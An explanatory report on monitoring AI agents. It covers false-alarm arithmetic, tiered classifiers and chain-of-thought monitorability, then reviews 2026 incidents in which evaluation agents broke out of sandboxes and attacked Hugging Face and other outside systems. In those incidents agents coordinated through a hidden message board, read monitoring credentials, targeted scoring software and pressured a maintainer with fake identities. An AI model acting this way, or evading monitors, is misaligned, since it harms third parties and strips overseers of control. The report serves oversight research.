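| Outcome | The reply from the database or mail service | Did the email leave the bank? |
| Delegation | The agent that asked, and the authority it passed on | Where did the mistake start? |
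| Privacy terms | Who may read each entry, and when the bank deletes it | May this reviewer open the passport scan? |

Some researchers want the format to capture evidence as well as events. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, calls the lack of a unified format a central open problem and proposes recording whether each piece of evidence supports or contradicts a claim. In the mistaken credit history case, such a record might show that the agent relied on a matching name even though the birth date contradicted the match. *AgentTrace* (2026) would log the agent's deliberations with its operations and their context. Both proposals are ambitious because someone, or more likely another model, has to extract the evidence and deliberations from free text and could get them wrong.

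A common format would let the bank read the credit bureau's records, but only a contract or a legal duty would make the bureau share them. Vehicle software already has traceability rules. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) predicts that, without a voluntary standard, the first traceability rule to cover several industries will come only after an incident.

### Ten harmful runs in a million

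Suppose the logs are good enough and the bank's agents complete one million runs a day, of which 10 are harmful. An automated monitor catches 95% of the harmful runs and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. On an average day, it raises 9.5 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a thousand is real. At five minutes per alarm, the reviewers need about 834 hours a day, the work of more than a hundred people on eight-hour shifts.

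The trouble is that harmful runs are rare. Raising the catch rate from 95% to 100% would add only half a true alarm a day and leave the workload almost unchanged. A single monitor would need a false positive rate of about 0.01% to cut the reviewers' time to about nine hours.

A second check is usually easier to build. Suppose it reads only the flagged runs, and keeps 95% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones. About 9 true alarms and 100 false ones remain, so the reviewers now need about 9 hours, and one alarm in twelve is real. But the system now misses about one harmful run in ten, up from one in twenty, because a harmful run reaches a person only if both checks catch it.

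This arithmetic assumes that the two checks err independently, so that the second is as accurate on flagged runs as on runs in general, which may well be false. For example, both checks could flag a harmless payment because it goes to a country with strict bank secrecy. If the second check kept 20% of the false alarms, 2,000 would remain. If it made exactly the same mistakes as the first, it would remove none.

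| Set-up | False alarms a day | True alarms a day | Hours of review | Harmful runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 10,000 | 9.5 | 834 | 0.5 in 10 |
| Two checks, independent errors | 100 | 9.0 | 9 | 1 in 10 |
| Two checks, the second keeps 20% of false alarms | 2,000 | 9.0 | 167 | 1 in 10 |
| Two checks, identical errors | 10,000 | 9.5 | 834 | 0.5 in 10 |

In the last row, the overlap makes the workload too high but also prevents further misses. The bank wants two checks that agree about harmful runs but not about harmless ones.

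In practice the bank would first work out how many runs its staff can review, then set the monitor's threshold to fit. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) makes this point, and notes that earlier research on monitoring allowed human review of 2% of runs, which would be 20,000 reviews a day at this bank. For some monitors, there may be no threshold that works. Suppose a monitor scores suspicion from 0 to 10 and gives a 10 to one harmless run in every thousand. Even if the bank investigates only the 10s, it gets 1,000 false alarms a day, which is too many if its staff can handle only 100.

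Published accuracy figures often hide this. Researchers commonly summarise a monitor with a score averaged over all possible thresholds, but *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) observes that nobody would ever use most of them. It also cautions that an overall limit on false alarms may not hold within each type of task. If a tenth of the bank's clients are foreign-owned, a 1% overall rate could mean 0.5% for domestic companies and 5.5% for foreign-owned ones, whose applications would be held up eleven times as often.

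### The cost of checking in tiers

Running a second check on the flagged runs alone also saves computing. Expressed as a share of what it costs to run the agents:

**total overhead = cost of the light check + share escalated × cost of the heavy check**

Suppose the light check adds 0.8% to the bill and sends 1% of runs to a heavy check that would add 20% if it ran on everything. The total overhead is 0.8% + 1% × 20% = 1%. Most of that comes from the light check because it runs every time. If the light check became too sensitive and escalated half of all runs, the overhead would rise to 10.8%.

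Anthropic has achieved something close to this with its constitutional classifiers, which are models trained to detect requests and answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports extra computing of 23.7% for the first version and roughly 1% for the new one, if applied to the traffic of Claude Opus 4.0. Harmless requests flagged by the light first-stage check go to a stronger classifier instead of being refused, so the first check can be oversensitive.

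*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes several steps that led to the savings. The researchers first used a classifier that reads each answer together with the request, which increased the system's compute by about 50%. They then put a lighter classifier in front, which used about a third as much compute as the heavy one and escalated around 10% of traffic. By the formula, the pair uses 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 times as much compute as running the heavy check on everything, and the light check makes up 77% of the total, which matches their own figure. Newer models and better engineering helped at least as much, since the updated heavy classifier needed only a third of the compute even when used alone.

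The last step replaced the light classifier with a probe, a very small program that reads internal numbers the main model already computes. In one example, a probe needs about 20,000 times less computation per word fragment than a small separate model. The final system escalated 5.5% of traffic and used 3.5% as much computation as the previous-generation system.

The probe also seems to make different mistakes from the other classifiers, which is what a two-stage system needs. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. But they measured this on attempted attacks. The bank's workload depends on whether the checks make the same mistakes on harmless runs, where the correlation could be quite different.

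The improvement in false alarms is smaller than in Anthropic's headline comparison, which sets a 0.05% refusal rate on harmless requests against 0.38% for the original system. In the paper's comparison on production traffic, the previous-generation design refused only 0.073% of requests, and two intermediate versions refused fewer than the final one. The reduction in computing is much more impressive.

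### Why long agent runs are harder

The bank may not be able to monitor its agents for 1%, because Anthropic's classifiers look for one family of harms, under written rules, in text that is usually harmful on its face. An agent's email containing a passport number may be exactly what the client asked for. To assess it, a monitor needs information about who authorised what, which may be fifty steps earlier or in another company's records.

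A monitor that rarely raises a false alarm on a single answer can still raise one in a much larger share of agent runs, because a run may include a hundred model calls. Cunningham and colleagues label each exchange as a whole, and in their comparison of probes and classifiers they cut test conversations off at 20,000 tokens, or word fragments. If each of a hundred calls had an independent 0.05% chance of a false flag, about 4.9% of harmless runs would contain at least one, or about 49,000 in every million. The true figure would probably be lower, since calls within a run are not fully independent.

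Longer runs can also take more compute to check. A monitor that rereads the entire trace after each of a hundred equal steps reads 5,050 steps' worth of text, compared with 100 if it reads each step once. Caching earlier results avoids much of the extra compute. Reading only the newest step avoids nearly all of it, but the monitor can then miss the combination of steps that makes the run harmful.

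Probes take little compute, but they need access to the model's internals, which a bank renting a hosted model doesn't have. The provider would have to run the probe and pass on the result, or the bank would have to use an open-weight model.

Few published figures exist for monitoring whole agent runs. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the company monitors all the tool-using work the model does for customers and that this comes "with significant compute cost", but it doesn't say how much. Srikumar and Nguyen quote Google DeepMind's plan for monitoring its internal agents, in which the company expects "increasingly costly measures". Both companies have far more computing power and expertise than a bank.

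Banks can still save money by focusing their monitoring on their riskiest agents. The Partnership on AI report suggests judging the need for monitoring by the stakes of an agent's actions, whether anyone can reverse them, and what the agent's design allows it to do, such as choosing its own tools or remembering earlier sessions. The onboarding agent scores high on all three because it handles personal financial data, sends emails and picks its own tools. An agent that summarises meetings could need only the light check.

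### Reading the chain of thought

The mistaken credit search looks ordinary in a log of actions, but the agent's chain of thought might include something like "two people match, so I'll use the first". A monitor that reads the chain of thought could catch the mistake before the agent turns the client away. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring chains of thought for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

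The signal depends on the model writing down what drives its decisions, but a model can reach a conclusion for one reason and write down another, or leave the reason out. Several OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a 2025 paper that called chain of thought valuable but "fragile", as Gizmodo noted when Astra came out.

The evidence since then has been discouraging. In its September 2026 documentation for Astra, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models. The decrease relative to GPT-5.6 Sol held across most output lengths, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI also found that Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. Astra could sometimes evade monitoring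 in tests where OpenAI pushed it to do so.

OpenAI notes, however, that the findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that in its other evaluations Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. It also saw no sign of the model hiding messages inside innocent-looking reasoning. OpenAI infers that the risk may be mostly confined to tasks that need little reasoning, presumably because a harder plan would have to appear in the written reasoning. This is only moderately reassuring for the bank, because picking the first of two matching names takes hardly any reasoning.

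The company also reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This suggests that Astra misbehaves less, provided the monitors detect misbehaviour equally well in both models. But if the flags depend partly on chain of thought, some of the drop could come from misbehaviour that has become harder to see, and the flag count alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

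Changes in model design could weaken the signal further. Press reports said that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that passes information through the same layers several times, so that more of the work can happen before any text appears. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that their main fear was that other companies might copy the technique and extend it until nobody could read their models' reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting nonprofit, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping chain of thought readable.

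OpenAI itself concludes that it needs ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning. Chain of thought is worth using where a bank's provider makes it available, but the bank's monitoring should still work tolerably well without it. The bank should also retest its monitors whenever it changes the underlying model, since a monitor that worked well on the old model's reasoning may miss things in the new model's.

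### Who has checked the monitor?

The example above assumed a 95% catch rate, but a real bank would struggle to measure its own. It could have people read runs that the monitor had passed to look for missed harm. If the monitor missed an average of one harmful run every two days, among roughly 990,000 unflagged runs a day, they would have to read about two million runs on average to find one miss.

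The practical alternative is to plant harmful runs and count how many the monitor catches. If it catches 95 out of 100, the true catch rate for runs of that kind is probably between about 89% and 98%. But planted runs contain only the harms the tester thought of. The main reason to monitor is to catch failures nobody predicted, and there is hardly any way to measure the catch rate for those in advance.

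A monitor that is itself a language model may miss the same mistakes as the agent, especially if both come from the same developer. For example, it might accept the agent's reasoning that "two people match, so I'll use the first." It also reads the same documents as the agent, so hidden instructions in them could affect both. A bank could reduce these risks by using a different developer's model, plain rules for the most dangerous actions, and occasional human review of unflagged runs. These measures still wouldn't give the bank a reliable estimate of how often rare harms occur. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* has a related problem, because several of its groups of test tasks contain too few examples to set an alarm threshold on some and check it on others.

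### Human review

Five minutes per alarm is probably optimistic. A reviewer looking at the import company's case has to read the flagged step, find the document behind it and decide whether the agent's judgement was defensible or discriminatory. Srikumar and Nguyen stress that reviewers need to know about lending as well as how to sort alerts. At twenty minutes each, even the 109 alarms left after two checks would take 36 hours of review a day.

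Reviewers also get worse when nearly everything they see is harmless. Srikumar and Nguyen write that network security analysts face thousands of alerts a day and routinely miss critical ones, and that 71% of staff in security operations centres report burnout. A bank that hired a hundred reviewers to handle 10,000 false alarms would have little reason to expect them to notice the nine or ten real ones.

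*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes treating reviewers' attention as a fixed capacity. The organisation would set a maximum load for each reviewer and track how long alarms wait, how long people spend on each one, and how often they overrule the agent. When the load exceeds the limit, the organisation would have to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or hire more reviewers. This is a good rule, but managers will be tempted to break it because pausing agents costs money immediately, while the effects of a rushed review may never be noticed.

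The same framework recommends slipping known errors into the queue to see whether reviewers catch them. This also keeps reviewers alert and gives them practice. For long traces, it suggests tools that search, group and summarise the records. These would save time, but a summary written by another model can leave out an important detail, so the reviewer needs an easy way back to the original record.

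### Response

The agent can email a passport scan seconds after reading it, before a reviewer opens the case. Software has to respond first to steps like that, and a person can decide afterwards. The Partnership on AI report recommends layering checks before an action, during the run and across several steps, since no single check will catch everything.

The false positive rate limits how drastic the automatic response can be. If the bank halted every run that the first check flagged, it would interrupt 10,000 legitimate onboardings a day. If it halted only the runs that the second check also flagged, it would interrupt about 100. So a sensible bank might respond to the first flag by holding outgoing mail and payments for the few seconds the second check takes. If the second check also flags the run, the bank could suspend it until a person has looked at it.

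The reviewers then need the authority to act. If an analyst sees a problem but has to ask another department to revoke the agent's access, the delay may outweigh any time saved by faster detection. The bank also has to staff the role at night. Spread evenly, 109 alarms a day come to about one every thirteen minutes, which one person could handle in five-minute reviews, but they won't arrive evenly. A faulty software update could set off thousands within minutes, and the bank should decide beforehand whether its agents keep working while the queue grows.

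### Harm that no single trace contains

Suppose a bank's agents wrongly reject 2% of applicants from one part of the city and 1% of everyone else. Each rejection has a plausible explanation, so a reviewer could read any number of traces one by one without finding the pattern. To detect it, the bank has to analyze decisions alongside applicants' characteristics across thousands of runs. Privacy rules may limit how much of that data the monitoring team can see.

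Other harms are split between agents, as when one summarises the passports and another sends the email. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a higher-level record that joins the separate records of agents working on the same investigation, and *Agent Flight Recorder* would have each delegated action point back to the request that caused it. Sampling can break these links. If the bank keeps one trace in a thousand at random, the chance of keeping both halves of a linked pair is one in a million. Linked runs need a shared identifier so that the bank keeps or discards them together.

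Monitoring is hardest when the activity spans several companies. A fraudster could apply to twenty banks on the same day with the same forged documents, and each bank's agent would receive one seemingly normal application. The banks would have to compare records quickly to notice. A common trace format would make that technically easier, but they would still need permission to share information about customers, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong.

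## Did the failures of 2026 come from missing tools or from tools left unused?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that agents under test had attacked, or tried to attack, outside computer systems. Most of the tests were cybersecurity evaluations, in which an agent has to break into a practice target so that testers can measure how dangerous the model could be. Testers switch off some of the usual safeguards because they learn little about a model's hacking ability if it refuses to hack. Several of these organisations have since published detailed accounts of what went wrong, which make it possible to check whether the tools were missing, too weak or unused.

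### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. From 11 to 13 July, agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into its production systems looking for answers to their test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Ravindran and Joshi, in an opinion piece for The New Indian Express, write that around 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 of them cooperated in the attack.

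OpenAI had meant these agents to work alone and offline. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), their sandboxes could reach a shared internal service for installing software. The agents left each other notes on that service and reached the internet through previously unknown flaws in it.

The company had several warnings. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents first reached the internet by this route on 26 May. Around the same time, an internal team noticed an agent using the improvised message board. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an evaluation whose agents were using the board, but on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. A week later the agents' traffic crashed the shared service. The security team found signs of a break-in, fixed what it had found and let the evaluations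 resume on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

Hugging Face detected the attack on its own systems and announced it on 16 July, as CSIS's *AI Agent Containment Failures* (2026) recounts. OpenAI connected the attack to its agents on 20 July, after an alert about something else the agents were doing. The connection came nine days after the break-in began and about eight weeks after staff first saw signs of trouble.

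The monitoring tools worked to some extent. People saw the activity in May and again in June, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not realize that agents were coordinating. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) takes this view in its title. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who can stop a run.

The delay may also have made the agents behave worse. The model behind most of the attack was in training while the message board and the internet route were open. OpenAI found that serious unauthorised communication increased during one of the training runs that produced the model, and that training sometimes rewarded agents for tampering with their environment. If someone had stopped those runs in May, the model would have had less practice at this behaviour.

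OpenAI also had a better tool than the one that raised the alerts. It already monitored the chain of thought in many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not in these evaluations. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may slightly overstate what the monitors it had at the time would have done, because OpenAI improved their ability to catch this sort of behaviour after studying the incident. In preliminary tests, a separate AI reviewer that OpenAI offers to customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run examined.

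A developer measuring a model's raw capabilities has to turn off safeguards that would block the model's actions, but can still monitor them. A classifier that blocks hacking would ruin a test of hacking, but a monitor that reads the run and alerts a person doesn't change the score unless that person has a reason to step in. Ravindran and Joshi are therefore only partly right when they argue that safeguards have to be off during these measurements and that this left no monitoring in place.

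Stopping the agents was slow too. OpenAI halted the evaluation on 20 July and reported three days later that it had shut down everything running on that family of models. It then found another version still in use and shut that down on 29 July. The company is now developing a tool that can halt evaluations by type across the whole organisation. Of all the safeguards in these incidents, this one comes closest to a missing tool, though apparently only because nobody had built it.

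### The organisations that Anthropic's models breached

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs. The review found six runs in which a model had gained access to real systems, belonging to three organisations in total. The earliest incidents dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months, yet Anthropic identified all three incidents within a day of starting the review on 23 July. The two organisations it managed to contact hadn't noticed either.

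Irregular, a contractor that builds test environments, hosted the evaluations. A misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic left the internet connected, so no agent had to break out of the test environment to get online. In its instructions, Anthropic told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access. In the most serious incident, the model got into a company's database and accessed several hundred rows of production data. In another, it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour.

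The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the targets were real and kept going. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility but concluded that it was in a simulation after all. A newer research model stopped, but only after compromising a company's application. Anthropic rightly warns against inferring a trend from three uncontrolled cases.

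The missing precautions were ordinary. Anthropic acknowledges that it could have checked the network connections beforehand, watched the runs live or read the logs more thoroughly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that the company largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. For most evaluations, it ran automated checks on only a sample of transcripts after the runs had finished. If Anthropic had checked one transcript in a hundred at random, it would have had about a 6% chance of picking any of the six bad runs.

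Within about a month of disclosing the incidents, Anthropic had deployed a classifier that detects attempts to probe or escape a test environment, blocks the action, ends the run and alerts a person. Anthropic evidently already had the means to build it. A month is not long enough to learn much about how often the classifier misses such attempts or raises false alarms.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which is how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. By the end of August it attributed them to both. The models had used motivated reasoning about whether their surroundings were real, and they had been willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic has since found a fourth breach, more than half a year after it happened, according to Ravindran and Joshi.

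### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The government's own testers had a similar experience. AISI's *Incident Report* covers one cyber challenge that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to pressure the volunteer maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledges that in several cases human vigilance prevented it and that a more capable agent might have succeeded.

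AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. The unsanctioned behaviour had gone on for at most about three days. Detection was much faster than at OpenAI or Anthropic, but this was partly luck, because the alert came from general security monitoring and not from a tool built to watch the evaluation. An agent whose traffic looked more ordinary might have gone undetected for longer.

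AISI says this was not a sandbox escape. It had opened the internet connection on purpose and turned off the developers' cyber classifiers. It already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so this is the clearest case of an operator not using a tool it had. AISI had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

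### Meta, Google and a shared contractor

Irregular also hosted the tests behind Meta's disclosure and a second OpenAI incident, which OpenAI reported on 4 August. ComplexDiscovery distinguishes this incident from the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI ran the Hugging Face evaluation on its own infrastructure, so ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* is wrong to trace every incident known at the time to Irregular.

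Irregular says the Meta incident had the same cause as Anthropic's. In a statement quoted in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), it denied that there had been a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". Anthropic's account of its own incidents supports this denial, though Irregular sells test environments and so has an interest in making it.

Google's case is harder to classify. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) mentions in passing that Google's Gemini attacked some websites. ITPro notes that Irregular lists Google as a customer, but that doesn't establish that Irregular hosted Google's test.

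### Did any agent break a properly configured sandbox?

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, claims in a note that no agent broke out of a properly configured sandbox in the incidents it reviewed. The claim is right about AISI and Irregular's customers, whose agents used connections that someone had left open. But it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's report that agents escaped its tested and validated sandbox through previously unknown flaws. After OpenAI fixed those flaws, the agents found another way out within about a day of the restart.

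One could reply that OpenAI's sandbox was badly configured. Untrusted code could reach a shared service that had its own internet connection, and many runs used the same credential for it, which is poor practice under least privilege. OpenAI has since removed the service from that environment. Anthropic now asks its partners to block all outside connections by default except to the model itself, a standard the July sandbox did not meet.

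But Anthropic wrote that standard after the incident. If a sandbox stops counting as properly configured once an agent escapes from it, no escape could disprove the claim. The Hugging Face case is a counterexample when judged by what OpenAI had validated at the time. The general danger was already known, though. The Stack reports that on 1 July an OpenAI engineer told a conference audience that models might attack the systems they run on, intentionally or not.

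The Singapore Consensus doesn't settle this dispute, although it found that many recent incidents were preventable with existing methods. Casper and Mindermann drew that finding from a meeting in May, two months before OpenAI or Anthropic disclosed anything. The document describes the science as comparatively mature for child sexual abuse imagery, but it still lists sandboxing and real-time monitoring among the research priorities for agents.

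### Would better security have been enough?

Ajeya Cotra of METR told Sabin (2026), in *AI labs are facing an agent control problem*, that focusing only on securing test environments is a "losing battle". Developers can harden a sandbox, but in six months they will put a much more capable agent inside it. If that agent is as determined to cheat as the 2026 agents were, it will look for any remaining holes.

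Cotra spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the incident with her colleague Hjalmar Wijk and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. She was struck that the agents carried on after finding the answers. They had become focused on the scoring software, which might catch them cheating.

Later events partly support her. Green recounts that in September, after OpenAI had tightened its controls, it caught another agent in contact with an outside chatbot and paused further training of its latest internal model. Monitoring tools are also targets. Axios reports that in July the agents could read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

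OpenAI's answer is to use several independent layers, so that an agent has to defeat all of them. This helps much more against one agent than against many. If an agent has a one in ten chance of defeating each layer, three layers would stop 999 of every 1,000 agents. With 1,200 agents trying, there would still be about a 70% chance that at least one got through, and it could tell the others how. The real odds are unknown, and agents that pool partial discoveries would do better. The layers therefore need to delay the agents, and someone has to notice and stop the run before they get through.

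The other approach is to make agents less inclined to break out. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that had allowed cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems. None of the publicly available models Anthropic tested in the same simulations misbehaved as badly. OpenAI found that adding the software and instructions its customers' agents run with could cut the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. These results are promising, but both companies were testing their own models. Anthropic also used another language model to simulate the outside world, and an agent that suspects it is in a simulation may behave differently outside one.

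Green discusses sandboxing directly, mostly by assessing other people's arguments. His criticisms of OpenAI are about basic security work. He writes that staff saw an agent posting to the message board in May and did nothing, and that after the July crash they rebuilt the service without fixing a publicly known flaw in the underlying system. The agents later used that flaw against OpenAI's own infrastructure, but not in the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI was this inconsistent about basic security, the July incident is a poor test of how well a carefully run sandbox would hold.

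Cotra's warning and the complaints about neglect are compatible. Known tools would probably have stopped the July attack, since a monitor OpenAI already had could have caught it in time. But the same tools may not stop an attack by a better model next year.

### Sorting the incidents

In the table below, a tool counts as unused if the operator already had it, or could have set it up with standard engineering, but did not have it working during the run. A misconfigured internet block therefore counts as unused. A tool counts as inadequate if it was running as intended and the agents defeated it.

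| Incident | How long it took to notice, and who noticed | State of the safeguards | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Staff saw signs in May; Hugging Face detected the attack itself; OpenAI traced it to its agents after nine days | Agents defeated the sandbox; chain-of-thought monitors were not running; staff did not escalate early alerts | Sandbox inadequate at this capability; monitor not used |
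| Anthropic's three organisations | About three months for the earliest; Anthropic, by searching old records | Internet open by mistake; no live monitoring of these runs | Tool not used |
| AISI's 122 runs | At most about three days; AISI's general security monitoring | Internet open on purpose; no monitor built for the evaluation | Tool not used |
| Meta, with Irregular | Time unclear; disclosed about a week after Anthropic's | Same misconfiguration as Anthropic's, according to Irregular | Tool not used |
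| OpenAI, with Irregular | Time unclear; disclosed on 4 August | Internet open by mistake | Tool not used |
| Google | Unclear | Unclear | Not classified |
| OpenAI's September training run | Time unclear; OpenAI | Agent reached an outside service despite tighter controls | Probably inadequate |

No incident clearly falls under "missing tool", and most fall under "not used". But counting each incident separately overstates the evidence for neglect, because the Anthropic, Meta and second OpenAI incidents involved the same contractor and apparently the same kind of mistake. They are closer to one failure that affected three developers than to three independent ones.

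Hindsight also biases investigators toward the "not used" verdict. Once they know what an agent did, they can nearly always name a tool that would have caught it. But that tool might have needed to detect a hundred other things as well, and its alert might have been one of thousands that day.

A deeper problem is that the incidents in Anthropic's evaluations don't show how well a live monitor would work, because nobody was running one. Such a monitor might miss subtler attacks or overwhelm its reviewers with false alarms. The table is decent evidence that developers neglected available safeguards in 2026, but it provides very little evidence for or against Srikumar and Nguyen's main claim, that monitoring fails at scale.

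### From cyber evaluations to ordinary deployments

These agents were working under unusual conditions. They were instructed to attack something, their developers had removed safeguards that customers' agents have, and some of their tasks may have been impossible. In the evaluation behind the Hugging Face attack, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. OpenAI also let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow. AISI says it has no clear indication of similar behaviour outside testing.

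The frequency of such behaviour in evaluations therefore can't be used to predict its frequency at a bank. Even between evaluations, the rates differ widely. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 8% of its runs, while Anthropic found breaches in about 0.004% of those it reviewed. AISI had allowed internet access and was counting a wider range of behaviour.

The reported cases are also only the ones that somebody found. Anthropic discovered its breaches only because a competitor's disclosure led it to look, and Green notes that outside investigators keep finding more traces of agent activity on public websites. The investigations have gaps too. The METR and Redwood team concentrated on 7 to 13 July and had to rely on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the attack, to sift more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators don't believe that agent deceived them but have no way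 to confirm this. Ravindran and Joshi point out that there has been no independent investigation of the agents' later move into OpenAI's own systems.

The human mistakes are probably more likely to recur at other organisations than the agents' behaviour is. A bank can easily leave a connection open, assume that a contractor has closed it, or store logs that nobody reads. It probably has fewer security specialists than OpenAI. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models breached did not know until Anthropic told them.

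The incentive to neglect safeguards isn't limited to testing either. Ravindran and Joshi blame commercial pressure, which makes a developer that slows down look imprudent. Anthropic describes something similar on a smaller scale. Its teams were creating training tasks faster than its systems could vet them, and during a month-long freeze in April, it flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use for problems such as misconfiguration or vulnerability to cheating. A bank that adds agents faster than its compliance team can review them would face the same choice between slowing down and skipping checks.

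Agents had already misbehaved outside hacking tests. On 8 May, an OpenAI agent had to complete a spreadsheet that relied on documents it couldn't open because it had no internet access. It tried to compromise the shared software service to get to them, but failed. The agent was still in training and lacked the safeguards of a finished product, but a bank's agent might get a similar task on any weekday.

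## What research would close the gaps?

More research could help with problems that remain even for careful operators, such as tracing one action through several companies or measuring how often a monitor misses harm. It would not have stopped Anthropic and its contractor from leaving an internet connection open in 2026. Five groups have published agendas for this kind of research since 2024. Their agendas overlap heavily, but the groups write for different audiences and disagree about where to start.

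### Five agendas

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) covers many of the problems that the later agendas take up. In it, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues argued that policymakers often lack the technical tools to carry out their own proposals. For example, policymakers had embraced watermarks for AI-generated content when it was unclear whether existing ones would do what they wanted.

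"Open Problems in Technical AI Governance" arranges its problems in a grid. One side lists actions a government might need to take, such as assessing, verifying or securing, and the other lists the targets of those actions, such as data, chips, models or deployed systems. The problems include evaluating groups of agents and checking what a cluster of chips is running. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that many of the tools they describe are speculative, and that solving every problem on the list would still not solve AI governance.

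*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) looks at the systems around the agent. It compares these systems to traffic lights and speed cameras, which constrain every driver, as opposed to training, which changes the driver. Its nine research directions include certifying an agent's properties, giving agents a separate channel into a website so that the site can isolate their traffic, and developing "commitment devices" that hold agents to agreements with one another.

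*Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (Nichols, Nevo and Greaves, 2025) reports on a workshop that the funder Schmidt Sciences organised with RAND and the security company Palo Alto Networks. It proposes actions to protect agents from attackers, protect what users entrust to agents, and protect everyone else from malicious agents. It labels each action as an open problem, a research need, an engineering need or a communication need. Of the fifteen actions for protecting agents from attackers, nine carry only the engineering label. The labels are approximate, but they suggest that much of the missing work is building things specialists already understand.

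Partnership on AI's *Preparing for AI Agent Governance* (September 2025) lists 12 main questions and 45 narrower ones about how agents work, what effects they have and which policies would help. It recommends that governments gather evidence, for instance through regulatory sandboxes, before they write prescriptive rules. These sandboxes are supervised trials of new systems, not the isolated computing environments of the same name.

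The Singapore Consensus is the broadest agenda. Its steering committee includes the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, and a Singaporean government official. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and the British, Japanese and Korean AI institutes contributed in a personal capacity.

Casper and Mindermann divide the research into four areas: assessing risk, building trustworthy systems, controlling them once they are running, and making society resilient to failures. Resilience became a separate area this year because incidents kept growing despite efforts to prevent them. For agents, their priorities include sandboxing, defences against prompt injection, real-time monitoring, adversarial tests of several agents together, and ways to identify agents. They also want benchmarks that better predict how reliable an agent will be in real work.

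| Agenda | What it asks for | Main audience | What it leaves aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuel and colleagues | Technical tools that governments could use to assess, verify and secure AI | Technical researchers and funders | Work that only makes models safer |
| Chan and colleagues | Shared systems outside the agent | Researchers and developers who would build them | Changes to the agent itself |
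| Nichols and colleagues | Defences for agents, for their users' assets and for third parties | The AI security community | Threats that are not specific to agents |
| Partnership on AI | Evidence about agents' uses, effects and regulation | Policymakers and researchers | Prescriptive rules, for now |
| Casper and Mindermann | Technical research in all four areas | Governments, funders and developers | Research on AI policy |

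The agreement between these agendas is weaker evidence than it looks, because Bengio, Casper and Chan all helped write the 2024 paper and contributed to the Singapore Consensus.

### Engineering and standards

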